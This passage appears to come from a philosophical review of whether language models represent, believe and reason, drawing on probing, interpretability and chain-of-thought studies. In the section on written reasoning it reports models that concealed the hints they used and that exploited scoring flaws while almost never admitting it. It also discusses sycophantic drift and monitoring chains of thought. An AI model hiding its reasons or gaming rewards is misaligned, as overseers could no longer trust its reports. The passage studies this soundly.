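Conversation is the difficult case. If a user tells a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, the model can stop calling it the capital of Texas, which looks like a response to a reason. A model can also pick up a rule from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it answers that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this looks like learning and not much like association, but they deny that it is rational persuasion. They argue that a reason can persuade someone only if that person believes it, and that a model would have to store its beliefs in its weights,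 which stay fixed during a conversation.

The whole case for purely associative minds depends on that last step. The resemblance between training and conditioning isn't enough to establish it, since parents also use praise and correction to teach children arithmetic, and the children end up able to reason about numbers. We also have to ask whether the trained system responds to reasons, which it would do in conversation. The example of the person with amnesia at the fridge suggests that a belief can give someone a reason even if it doesn't last. If a model's activations can serve as such short-lived beliefs, then what a user types can give the model reasons.

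### Beliefs that cannot change

The fixed weights also matter for a different argument about belief. Helton (2020) argues in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* that someone who has strong evidence against a belief, and nothing that undercuts the evidence, ought rationally to revise the belief. For example, if you believe that there is coffee made and then see an empty pot, you ought to change your mind. But people ought to revise a mental state only if they can. So a state that its owner cannot revise in response to such evidence is not a belief, though it may be a supposition or a pretence.

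Helton requires only that believers be able to revise their beliefs, not that they usually do so. A stubborn person who hardly ever gives up an opinion can still believe it, provided that they could give it up with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. The view therefore allows for a lot of human irrationality. Helton also accepts the implication that someone who sincerely asserts a delusion, acts on it and draws conclusions from it, but cannot revise it, doesn't believe it.

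Goldstein and Levinstein address the worry that a language model cannot revise anything after training. Retraining would not meet Helton's requirement, because developers would be changing the model, and Helton asks what the subject can do with its present abilities. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn within a conversation. A model that has just seen the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi will often do better when asked for Marie Curie's. They also cite a 2021 finding by Xie and colleagues that GPT-2, an early language model, learned from examples in its prompt much as an ideal reasoner would. The model loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, but people also forget things they have learned.

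Goldstein and Levinstein reply by distinguishing occurrent beliefs, which are currently active, from dispositional beliefs, which are stored. In a model, activations would correspond to occurrent beliefs and weights to dispositional ones. They conclude that a model could pass the test for occurrent beliefs even if its stored states fail it. Suppose that a model's weights carry the information that Ruth's shop closes at seven, and a user pastes in a notice saying that it now closes at eight. The model uses the new time until the conversation ends, but gives the next user the old one. Awkwardly, their account implies that the model may have believed that the shop closes at eight, but that its stored information that the shop closes at seven was never a belief, even though it produces nearly all the model's answers on the subject. Helton's wording may allow a milder verdict, because it counts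 suspending a state as one way of revising it, and the notice temporarily stops the stored information from guiding the model's answers.

### How well models respond to new evidence

Both the case for association and the worry about fixed weights would lose much of their force if models changed their answers during a conversation as the evidence requires. Researchers usually measure this against Bayes' rule, which gives the correct size of a change of mind. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, it can be written as

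odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

Suppose Ruth is 80% confident that the shop has beer, which is odds of 4 to 1. A neighbour tells her that the shelf is empty. He would say this with probability 0.8 if the shop had no beer, and with probability 0.1 if it had some, since he may have looked at the wrong shelf. Her new odds are 4 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.5, so her confidence should fall to one third. If a second neighbour makes an independent report, she multiplies her odds by the ratio for that report too. The order of the reports does not change the product.

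Studies from 2025 found both progress and clear mistakes. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared base models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones followed the theorem more closely. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a model that started with a strong opinion and then received 25 facts in favour of it and 25 against. Its confidence dropped to 0.51, as if it had never had an opinion, whereas a calculation that combined the earlier opinion with the evidence gave 0.74. The model gave its earlier opinion too little weight. People tend to make the opposite mistake and cling to what they thought before. The model's error also differs from the lutefisk case, in which new information has no effect on the nausea.

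The order of the evidence can also affect models' judgements. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models in simulated trials came fairly close to the correct probabilities by default. But when weak evidence followed strong evidence, their probability of convicting fell sharply, even when they were told to follow Bayes' rule. Psychologists have found order effects in human judgement too, so this alone can't show that models fail a standard that people meet.

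Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, ran a more demanding test. One task was a version of Twenty Questions about animals. Another, ProteinWorld, used invented protein classes, properties and experiments, with randomly chosen probabilities, so models could not have seen the answers in training. After each experiment, the researchers compared the model's probabilities with the correct ones. Models that answered without writing out their reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule. When an exact solution existed, recent reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also write and run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. The computer did the arithmetic in those cases, but the model had to turn the evidence into the right calculation, as a statistician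 does when using software.

Models sometimes change their answers for reasons other than evidence. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark of how well models track their users' changing beliefs, distinguishes revision based on new evidence from sycophantic drift, in which a model's own bias changes the answer although it has learned nothing new. A model that gives way because a user repeats an objection has drifted. Drift is a poor explanation of the ProteinWorld results, because a tendency to please would not produce the correct probability for each class of protein. The results do leave open whether the written reasoning produces the answer, which needs separate experiments.

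As a claim about performance, then, the premise that ChatGPT would not respond correctly to its evidence no longer holds in general. It is true of some models when they answer without reasoning first, but not of the best reasoning models on problems like these. OpenAI has also replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times since 2024, so a finding about how well it reasoned then is weak evidence of how well it reasons now. If anything, Davidson's idea now favours the machines, since he thought an interpreter should look for a largely rational pattern. But he also held that thought depends on communicating with others about a shared world.

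Stoljar and Zhang can avoid all these results by insisting that a model's evidence is only about tokens. That version of the argument would apply to any later system that works on text, even one that never made a mistake. But it no longer depends on how models reason. It would mean that a model that finds the correct probabilities in ProteinWorld has evidence about the words in its prompt but none about the proteins they describe. A person solving the same problem on paper would also have only the words to go on, but would understand them.

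## Are the internal states of a language model about anything?

In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. When someone asked him for seven times two, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. He was actually responding to cues that the people around him didn't know they were giving. His answers were correct, but whatever was going on inside him was about people, not numbers. *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) uses the case to argue that to tell whether a language model understands anything, we need to know what its internal states represent. A model that finds the right probabilities in ProteinWorld might be keeping track of proteins or only of words. To decide which, we need a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another.

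### Four theories of representation

Smoke carries information about fire, because where there is smoke there is usually fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske based a theory of representation on this relation. In his strict version, a state carries the information that *p* if the probability of *p* given that state is 1, provided that background conditions are normal. Other philosophers require only that the state make *p* more probable. The amount of information that a state R carries about a feature z is

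I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H(z) is our uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know R. Suppose that Ruth's fridge is as likely to contain beer as not, which is one bit of uncertainty. A perfect fridge sensor removes the whole bit. A sensor that gives the wrong reading one time in ten removes about half of it (0.53 bits).

A state can carry information about something without representing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses the map to find out about ink. A representation also has to be capable of being wrong, which is hard to explain in terms of information alone. If flies and the occasional bee both trigger the same state in a frog's brain, that state carries the information that a fly or a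 bee is nearby, so it would never be wrong, even when the frog snaps at a bee.

Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, explained mistakes by how a state's causes depend on one another. Zebras cause people to think "zebra", and so do mules painted with stripes. But the mules have this effect only because zebras do, while zebras would have it even if painted mules didn't. The thought is therefore about zebras, and someone who has it in front of a painted mule has made a mistake. Fodor also required a representation to help produce behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.

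According to structural theories, a set of internal states represents something by mirroring its structure, just as a map represents a city because the distances between its symbols mirror the distances between places. But one structure can fit several things. The same grid of lines could be a map of two different towns, for example. These theories therefore usually need another condition, besides structure, to settle what the states are about.

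According to teleosemantics, a view defended by Millikan and others, a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to track. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and they have these states today because the states helped earlier toads catch flies. Because such a state has a function, it can fail to perform it, which explains how it can be wrong. It is less clear exactly what the function is. It might be to detect flies, or to detect small, dark, moving things, which around toads are often flies. The same uncertainty matters a great deal for language models.

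### A network that learned a board game

The most thoroughly studied example is a small network that plays Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves such as F5 D6 C3, without the rules, a board or any indication of which squares were next to each other. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

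Memorising the games could not have produced this result. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. Some positions in the excluded games can also be reached through other moves, but the network was trained only on lists of moves, not on positions.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Othello-GPT's activations therefore carry a great deal of information about the board, as Dretske's theory requires.

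But even if the activations merely stored the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from that list, without the network ever doing so. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility because the successful probes were nonlinear, so they could do some computation of their own. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. The comparison with the untrained network partly answers this objection, since the untrained network's activations also preserve some information about the moves.

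Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that earlier linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong distinction. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes for this distinction classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, even though a linear probe is far too simple to compute the rules of Othello.

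Both groups also tested whether the network uses the information. They changed the activations so that a probe would read one square differently, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They counted as errors any legal moves missing from the network's top predictions and any illegal moves among them.

| Change to the board in the activations | Average errors if the change had no effect | Average errors after the change |
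|---|---|---|
| One square, position possible in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One square, position impossible in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Disc changes owner (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc disappears (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The predictions followed the altered board almost perfectly, even when no legal game could have led to it. This meets Fodor's requirement that a representation help to produce behaviour. It also counts against the idea that the network relies on familiar sequences, since it cannot have seen a sequence that leads to such a position.

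The structural theory also fits. Li and colleagues changed the squares one at a time to see which affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. So the relations among the internal states match those among the squares, and the network's success depends on this match. Training also involved selection, because it kept the changes to the weights that reduced prediction errors, and keeping track of the board reduces those errors. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that natural selection works on random mutations while training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, but they see no reason why this should matter. Either process can give a state a function that it can perform well or badly.

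If a state can be wrong, its errors should explain some of the system's mistakes. Millière and Buckner describe how to test this with grammar. A model might write "are" after a singular subject. If a probe classifies the subject as plural, and changing the activations to represent a singular subject makes the model write "is", then the mistake probably came from a state that wrongly represented the subject as plural.

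### One board or many rules?

If Othello-GPT worked out the board first and then chose a move, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared first. Few squares are empty late in the game, and most of those are likely to be legal moves, so the network may be able to find them by a shortcut. Yet editing the board in the activations still changed the predicted moves to match in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcut. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the network updates the board and then predicts moves from it. This procedure can only partly explain the network's predictions in late positions.

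A 2024 analysis by Lin and others, discussed by Goldstein and Levinstein and by Millière and Buckner, suggests that the network has learned many separate rules, each of which applies to a small part of the board, rather than a compact method. One such rule might be that B4 changes hands if a player has just played A4, the opponent holds B4, and the player holds C4. The rules sometimes conflict, and the network adds up their results.

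This finding is compatible with the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board, because the network's predictions follow the board state however it arrived at that state. Similarly, someone who recognises where she is from dozens of unrelated landmarks still has a view about where she is. The finding does count against the stronger claim that the network has a single coherent model of the game. A collection of local rules may fail in unusual positions, and Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that relying on one makes the network's behaviour look less psychological. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to play out possible moves. It may represent the current position without being able to explore what could happen next.

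### Larger models and the real world

Othello-GPT was tiny by current standards, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with accuracy up to 99%, and that they learned very similar features. The original result therefore doesn't depend on a quirk of one network. But Yuan and Søgaard trained these models on Othello too, and Othello is an unusually easy case because a list of moves completely determines the board and, as Goldstein and Levinstein observe, the rules work much like a grammar that permits some sequences and forbids others. A text about Ruth's fridge doesn't determine what is in the fridge, and may be false.

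There is some evidence that models trained on ordinary text also represent the world it describes. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024, discussed by Goldstein and Levinstein) gave Llama-2 models the names of places and events and trained linear probes on the activations. The probes could predict where the places were and when the events happened, and the plotted locations resembled a map of the world. In 2025, researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and found that the same internal features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, with only the last step depending on the language. These features can't simply stand for particular words, because the words differ between the languages.

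The negative results are mostly about coherence. Vafa and others (2024) tested whether models recognize that two sequences leading to the same situation allow the same continuations. For example, the same roads should be open from a street corner whichever route led there. Models that did well on earlier tests varied in how well they met this standard, and the results for city maps were poor. Other researchers found that models which had learned that A is B often failed to answer that B is A. Models of about GPT-4o's quality also failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle about what other people know. These last failures are weak evidence about today's stronger models, but they show that a model can represent many facts without connecting them as a person would. Millière and Buckner consider it controversial whether full-scale language models use structures that match the real world,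 as Othello-GPT does with its board.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics can accept all of these findings and still deny that a model's states are about anything outside language. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, because every definition would lead only to more words. He called this the symbol grounding problem. For a sceptic, the map inside Llama-2 is like that dictionary, because it puts "Paris" in the right relation to "Berlin" but doesn't connect either word to a city.

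Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus listens in and learns the patterns of their small talk so well that it could imitate either of them. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. The octopus has never seen a catapult or anything else on the islands. Bender and Koller argue that it would not understand the description, and that any system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test for the same reason.

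The phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender and others introduced in 2021, draws attention to the fact that pretraining rewards predicting text. If selection during training gives a model's internal states a function, that function would seem to be tracking text, and the philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that next-token prediction is the wrong kind of objective for producing states whose function is to track the world. Together with the grounding problem, this makes a powerful argument, because further probing can't refute it. Probing would give much the same results whether a state tracks cities or what people write about cities.

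### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that cats cause people to write about cats, and this text causes a model to have certain activations, so a causal chain runs from cats to the activations. The chain is long, but representation doesn't always require direct contact. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the barometer, which represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading; a fall in air pressure causes both. The reply answers Harnad if any reliable connection to the world is enough for representation. It doesn't answer the point about selection, because the activations also depend on the text, which is much closer to them in the same chain.

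Another reply is that predicting text may require keeping track of what the text is about. Shai and others (2024) trained networks on sequences produced by a process whose states the networks never observed. The networks' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. Scientists likewise form hypotheses about things too small to see by studying the patterns those things cause. A sufficiently intelligent octopus might do the same with catapults. Goldstein and Levinstein think the octopus would carry information about the catapult, but they are unsure whether it would have an internal state with the right structure, effects or history.

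A network trained only to predict can learn to calculate if that is the best way to predict the answer, although the parrot comparison also suggests that it can only repeat. In work from 2023 that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, Nanda and others trained a network to predict the answers in modular addition, which is how hours add up on a clock (five hours after nine is two). At first the network memorised the examples, so it got all of those right but did badly on new ones. After much more training with the same objective, it also answered new ones correctly, by converting the numbers into positions on a circle and adding those.

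Experiments with GPT-3 suggest that a little contact with the world might be enough to ground a lot of language. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed it small grids of zeros containing a single 1, whose position was labelled north or east. It could then label south and west correctly, and it adapted when they rotated the directions. Similarly, examples of reds helped it identify blues. The model had evidently learned from text how directions and colours relate to one another. A sceptic will reply that the grids were also text, so the experiment connected words only to more symbols.

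Training on images answers that complaint more directly. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini process pictures and words in a shared internal space. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found features that respond to the same thing in several languages and in both text and pictures. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the grounding objection is fragile because it depends on a limitation that many models no longer have. Searle would not be persuaded, since he argued that a camera would only give the man in his room more symbols.

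Mollo and Millière (2025), as summarised by Millière and Buckner, argue that processing images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to be about the world. On their view, what a state is about depends on what it was selected for, so they look at posttraining. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer factually correct ones, training selects states because they help the model get the facts right. Those states would then have the function of tracking the world, even in a model that has never processed an image.

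This is the best answer to the parrot argument because it accepts that selection matters and identifies a form of selection with the right target. But raters have to rely on their own beliefs about what is correct, and they may also reward what they like to hear, so training on their ratings could select states for tracking human opinion. Feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs or whether the fridge contains beer, would make a stronger case. How far a model's states are about the world may therefore differ between models, and between subjects within the same model.

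### A representation is not yet a belief

Ruth can want beer in her fridge, and so represent it there, without believing that there is any. Similarly, a model continuing a detective story needs states that represent a murder, but it need not believe that anyone has died. Othello-GPT's representation of the board also does not play the causal role of a belief, because the network uses it only to predict moves and has no desires for it to combine with. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore claim with confidence that models have representations, but leave open whether they have beliefs. Most theories also require a believer to have reasonably stable dispositions to act, and small changes to a prompt can change a model's behaviour.

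Some researchers have looked for an internal signal that would distinguish statements a model accepts as true from those it merely represents. They give the model many true and false statements, record its activations and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new statements, that suggests, but does not establish, that it detects the model's beliefs.

Levinstein and another philosopher, Daniel Herrmann, tested this conclusion in 2024. They took probes trained on one set of statements and applied them to the negations of the same statements. According to Millière and Buckner, the probes did worse than chance, so they must have been responding consistently to something other than truth. A probe that ignored the word "not", for example, would classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as true and get every negation wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that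 a probe may respond to something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. A probe's success on ordinary statements is therefore poor evidence that it has found a mark of truth, though the models may still have had beliefs, because a probe could miss a mark that was there.

Herrmann and Levinstein also proposed four standards that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

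- Accuracy: the state should tend to match the facts. If it marks "the shop closes at seven" as true, the shop should usually close at seven.
- Coherence: a state that marks this sentence as true should mark "the shop does not close at seven" as false, and should treat paraphrases alike.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as shops, chemistry and French history.
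- Use: the model should rely on the state in producing its answers, so that changing the state changes what the model writes.

Accuracy is a sensible standard for measuring belief, even though people have plenty of false beliefs. If a supposed belief state hardly ever matched the facts, we would have little reason to think that it marked what the model takes to be true. Davidson gives a similar reason for assuming that a speaker is mostly right. But a state that tracks what people commonly write could also meet this standard, because on most subjects what people commonly write is true. Statements that are widely repeated but false would be the most useful tests. Coherence has to be a matter of degree, as it is in people. Herrmann and Levinstein think current methods of reading beliefs from a model do not meet all four standards together.

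Measuring how strongly a model believes something is no easier. Keeling and Street (2025), whom Millière and Buckner discuss, examine three methods and reject them all. The first is to ask the model how confident it is, but its answer is also randomly sampled text. The second is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the result depends on the temperature, a sampling setting the user can change. The third is to read the probability of the next token, but this measures confidence in a word rather than in a claim. When asked for the capital of France, a model may give "Paris" a probability of only 0.6 because it could equally well begin with "The capital is", even if it has no doubt about the answer.

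A newer method uses one language model to interpret another's activations. In 2026 work cited by Goldstein and Levinstein, Karvonen and others trained "activation oracles", which take these activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. The oracles answered questions far from those in their training and detected undesirable tendencies that further training had introduced into a model. Researchers could in principle ask an oracle whether a model treats a statement as true or only as part of a story. But an oracle can do far more computation of its own than the nonlinear probes that first read Othello-GPT's board, so it may work out a plausible answer that the model never reached. The only way to rule this out is to change the activations the oracle relied on and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

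## Do models reason, or only write text that looks like reasoning?

A network could represent that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas without ever combining the two facts. Researchers can test whether one state leads to another because of what both are about by changing what a state represents, as they did with Othello-GPT's board, and seeing whether the later states and the answer change to match. Ruth would pass such a test. If someone convinced her that the shop closed at six, she would conclude that she couldn't get there after work.

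### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced several computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They first built a substitute for parts of the network out of features, which are components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They used the substitute to form hypotheses about which features activate which others, then tested these by changing activations in the original model. When they gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it completed it with "Austin".

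1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, while "state" and "capital" activate features of their own.
2. The Dallas and state features together activate features for Texas, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer.
3. The capital features activate other features that push the model towards naming a capital.
4. Together with the Texas features, these activate a feature that promotes the word "Austin".

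To test whether the Texas features affected the answer, the researchers suppressed them and activated the features that the model had used for a similar question about a Californian city. The model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia made it answer "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire made it answer "Constantinople", although the question still mentioned Dallas each time. The model can't have been completing a familiar sentence, because nobody writes that Constantinople is the capital of the state containing Dallas.

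Gottlieb and colleagues, who suspect that models think only by association, could still describe this as two associations in a row, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Each step alone does look more like recall than inference, but people also recall that Austin is the capital of Texas rather than work it out. The inference lies in using one remembered fact to decide which other fact is relevant. The swap suggests that the model does this, because the state that the features represent determines which capital it names. The researchers also found a weaker path straight from Dallas to Austin, which does look like mere association, so a single answer may come partly from reasoning and partly from association.

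The method, which the researchers also used to study how the model plans rhymes, gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, done with a different method, on 50 questions and three newer models. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to think of a spider, which the prompt doesn't name. When Gurnee's team replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across all the questions, the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

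The pattern for "spider" might have contained a trace of "eight", in which case the researchers would have swapped the answer along with the animal. To test this, they compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer directly. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network, which suggests that the model identified the animal before the number. The failed trials are harder to interpret because the model may have answered some questions in another way, or the researchers may have missed the pattern it was using.

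### A sum and its explanation

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at once to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, in the low nineties. The other finds the last digit, in effect using a learned rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. The model uses some of the same circuitry in different contexts, such as working out the year in a journal citation from the volume number, so it has learned something about numbers that doesn't depend on seeing a plus sign.

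When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the model had used a different method. Training explains the mismatch fairly well. Training a model to predict text rewards it for getting sums right and, separately, for explaining them as people do, but doesn't require the explanation to describe the model's own method.

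A false explanation doesn't show that no reasoning took place. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the addition case with human choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. We conclude that what these people say about their reasons is unreliable evidence of how they chose, not that they never think.

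The intermediate results of a calculation are easier to find in a model than the method it uses to compute each one. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing out any steps. Their method found 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. Changing activations at those layers confirmed that the model was using them for the corresponding steps. This is close to what people mean by doing a calculation in their heads.

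### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Reasoning models usually write their working down, but this chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer. In one example, Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out, and told it that they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote a series of steps that ended in 4. The researchers traced the computation and found that the model had started from the 4 and chosen a value for the cosine that would lead to it.

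Researchers can test for this without looking inside a model. They ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask the question again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed the answer. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Their measure of how faithful the text is to the process behind it is

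faithfulness = answers that switch to the hint and acknowledge it / all answers that switch to the hint

If a hint changes 40 answers and the model acknowledges it in 10 of them, faithfulness is 25%.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models that used a hint to answer a question acknowledged it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so 39% of the time. The six kinds of hint included an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a message giving the model an answer that someone had obtained without authorisation. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out for brevity. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model in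 settings where a flaw let it earn a high score for wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

A chain of thought can be incomplete and still help to produce the answer. Ruth might choose a beer partly because of an advertisement she has forgotten and partly by comparing prices, but mention only the prices. Researchers can change the text to test whether it affects the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. The final answer changed often on some tasks and seldom on others. Gurnee and colleagues found further evidence that the text can help. They gave Sonnet 4.5 school maths problems while suppressing the internal patterns that models use for silent multi-step reasoning. It did much worse when it had to answer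 at once, but the drop was much smaller when it could write out the steps. The written steps seem to have carried information that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

This suggests that text should be more faithful when a model needs it to reach its answer. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint test with hints that took some work to use, such as an answer that the model had to calculate first. The models almost always showed that work in their text. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer chains of thought generally made it easier for a second model to detect what the first was doing.

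Contradictions are another sign of invented reasons. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked again with the two things swapped. Some models answered "yes" to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers found such patterns in 13% of question pairs with GPT-4o mini but in only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length, even though that model had acknowledged only a quarter of the hints. There is therefore no single rate at which models give their real reasons. A model's written reasoning is fairly good evidence of how it got the answer if it needed the text for a long calculation, but much weaker evidence if it could have answered immediately.

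### The Illusion of Thinking

Another way to tell reasoning from imitation is to make a problem harder without changing the principle behind it. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested models on each. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved getting pairs of people across a river, swapping coloured checkers and rearranging blocks.

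Models that wrote out no reasoning did as well as reasoning models, or better, on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models started writing less, although they had space left. They did hardly any better at the Tower of Hanoi when the researchers gave them the algorithm. The researchers took these results as evidence that the models had not learned to reason in a general way.

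One critic, Alex Lawsen, pointed out in a reply written with the help of Claude that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Six pairs can't cross in a three-person boat under the puzzle's rules, yet the researchers counted the models' failure to get them across as a failure of reasoning. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limits. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, the models he tried wrote one.

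We should also expect a sudden collapse from a model that understands the puzzle but occasionally slips. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, and its slips are independent, the probability of completing *k* moves without an error is *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.999, a model would solve the seven-disc puzzle 88% of the time, the ten-disc puzzle 36% of the time and the fifteen-disc puzzle essentially never. Most people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

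This doesn't account for everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river puzzle with an 11-move solution. The Apple researchers suggested that the model had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training. If so, some of its success depended on familiarity. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the two puzzles with changes that answered the critics. Models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when they could give their solution a few moves at a time. But they easily solved river puzzles with more than a hundred pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions.

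Later work made the collapse look much less like a fixed limit. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They split the task into single moves and chose each one by a vote among several model calls. They also supplied the strategy, so the result shows that models can reliably carry out a very long procedure, not that they can discover it. The experiments by Filbry and colleagues with invented proteins are better evidence about unfamiliar problems. The models in the Apple study all date from early 2025 or before, so their failures are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

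### Injected thoughts

Thinking doesn't require introspection, since Ruth can plan her journey without paying attention to her own planning. But the addition case raises the question of whether models can ever report their internal states correctly. Ordinary conversation can't answer this, because models are trained on many human descriptions of thoughts and feelings and can produce similar ones whatever is going on inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by putting a known "thought" into the network and asking the model about it.

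To find a pattern for bread, for example, he asked the model to tell him about bread, recorded its activations just before the response and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in only some trials, and asked in every trial whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and identified it correctly before the word had appeared in its own text. Otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own output.

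Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best choice of layer and strength. Without an injection, the commercial models gave no false alarms in 100 trials, though that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Guessing is unlikely to explain the 20% success rate, because success required naming the right word as well as detecting the injection. When Lindsey injected the patterns during unrelated questions whose answer was no, the model still answered no, so the injections weren't just making it more likely to say yes.

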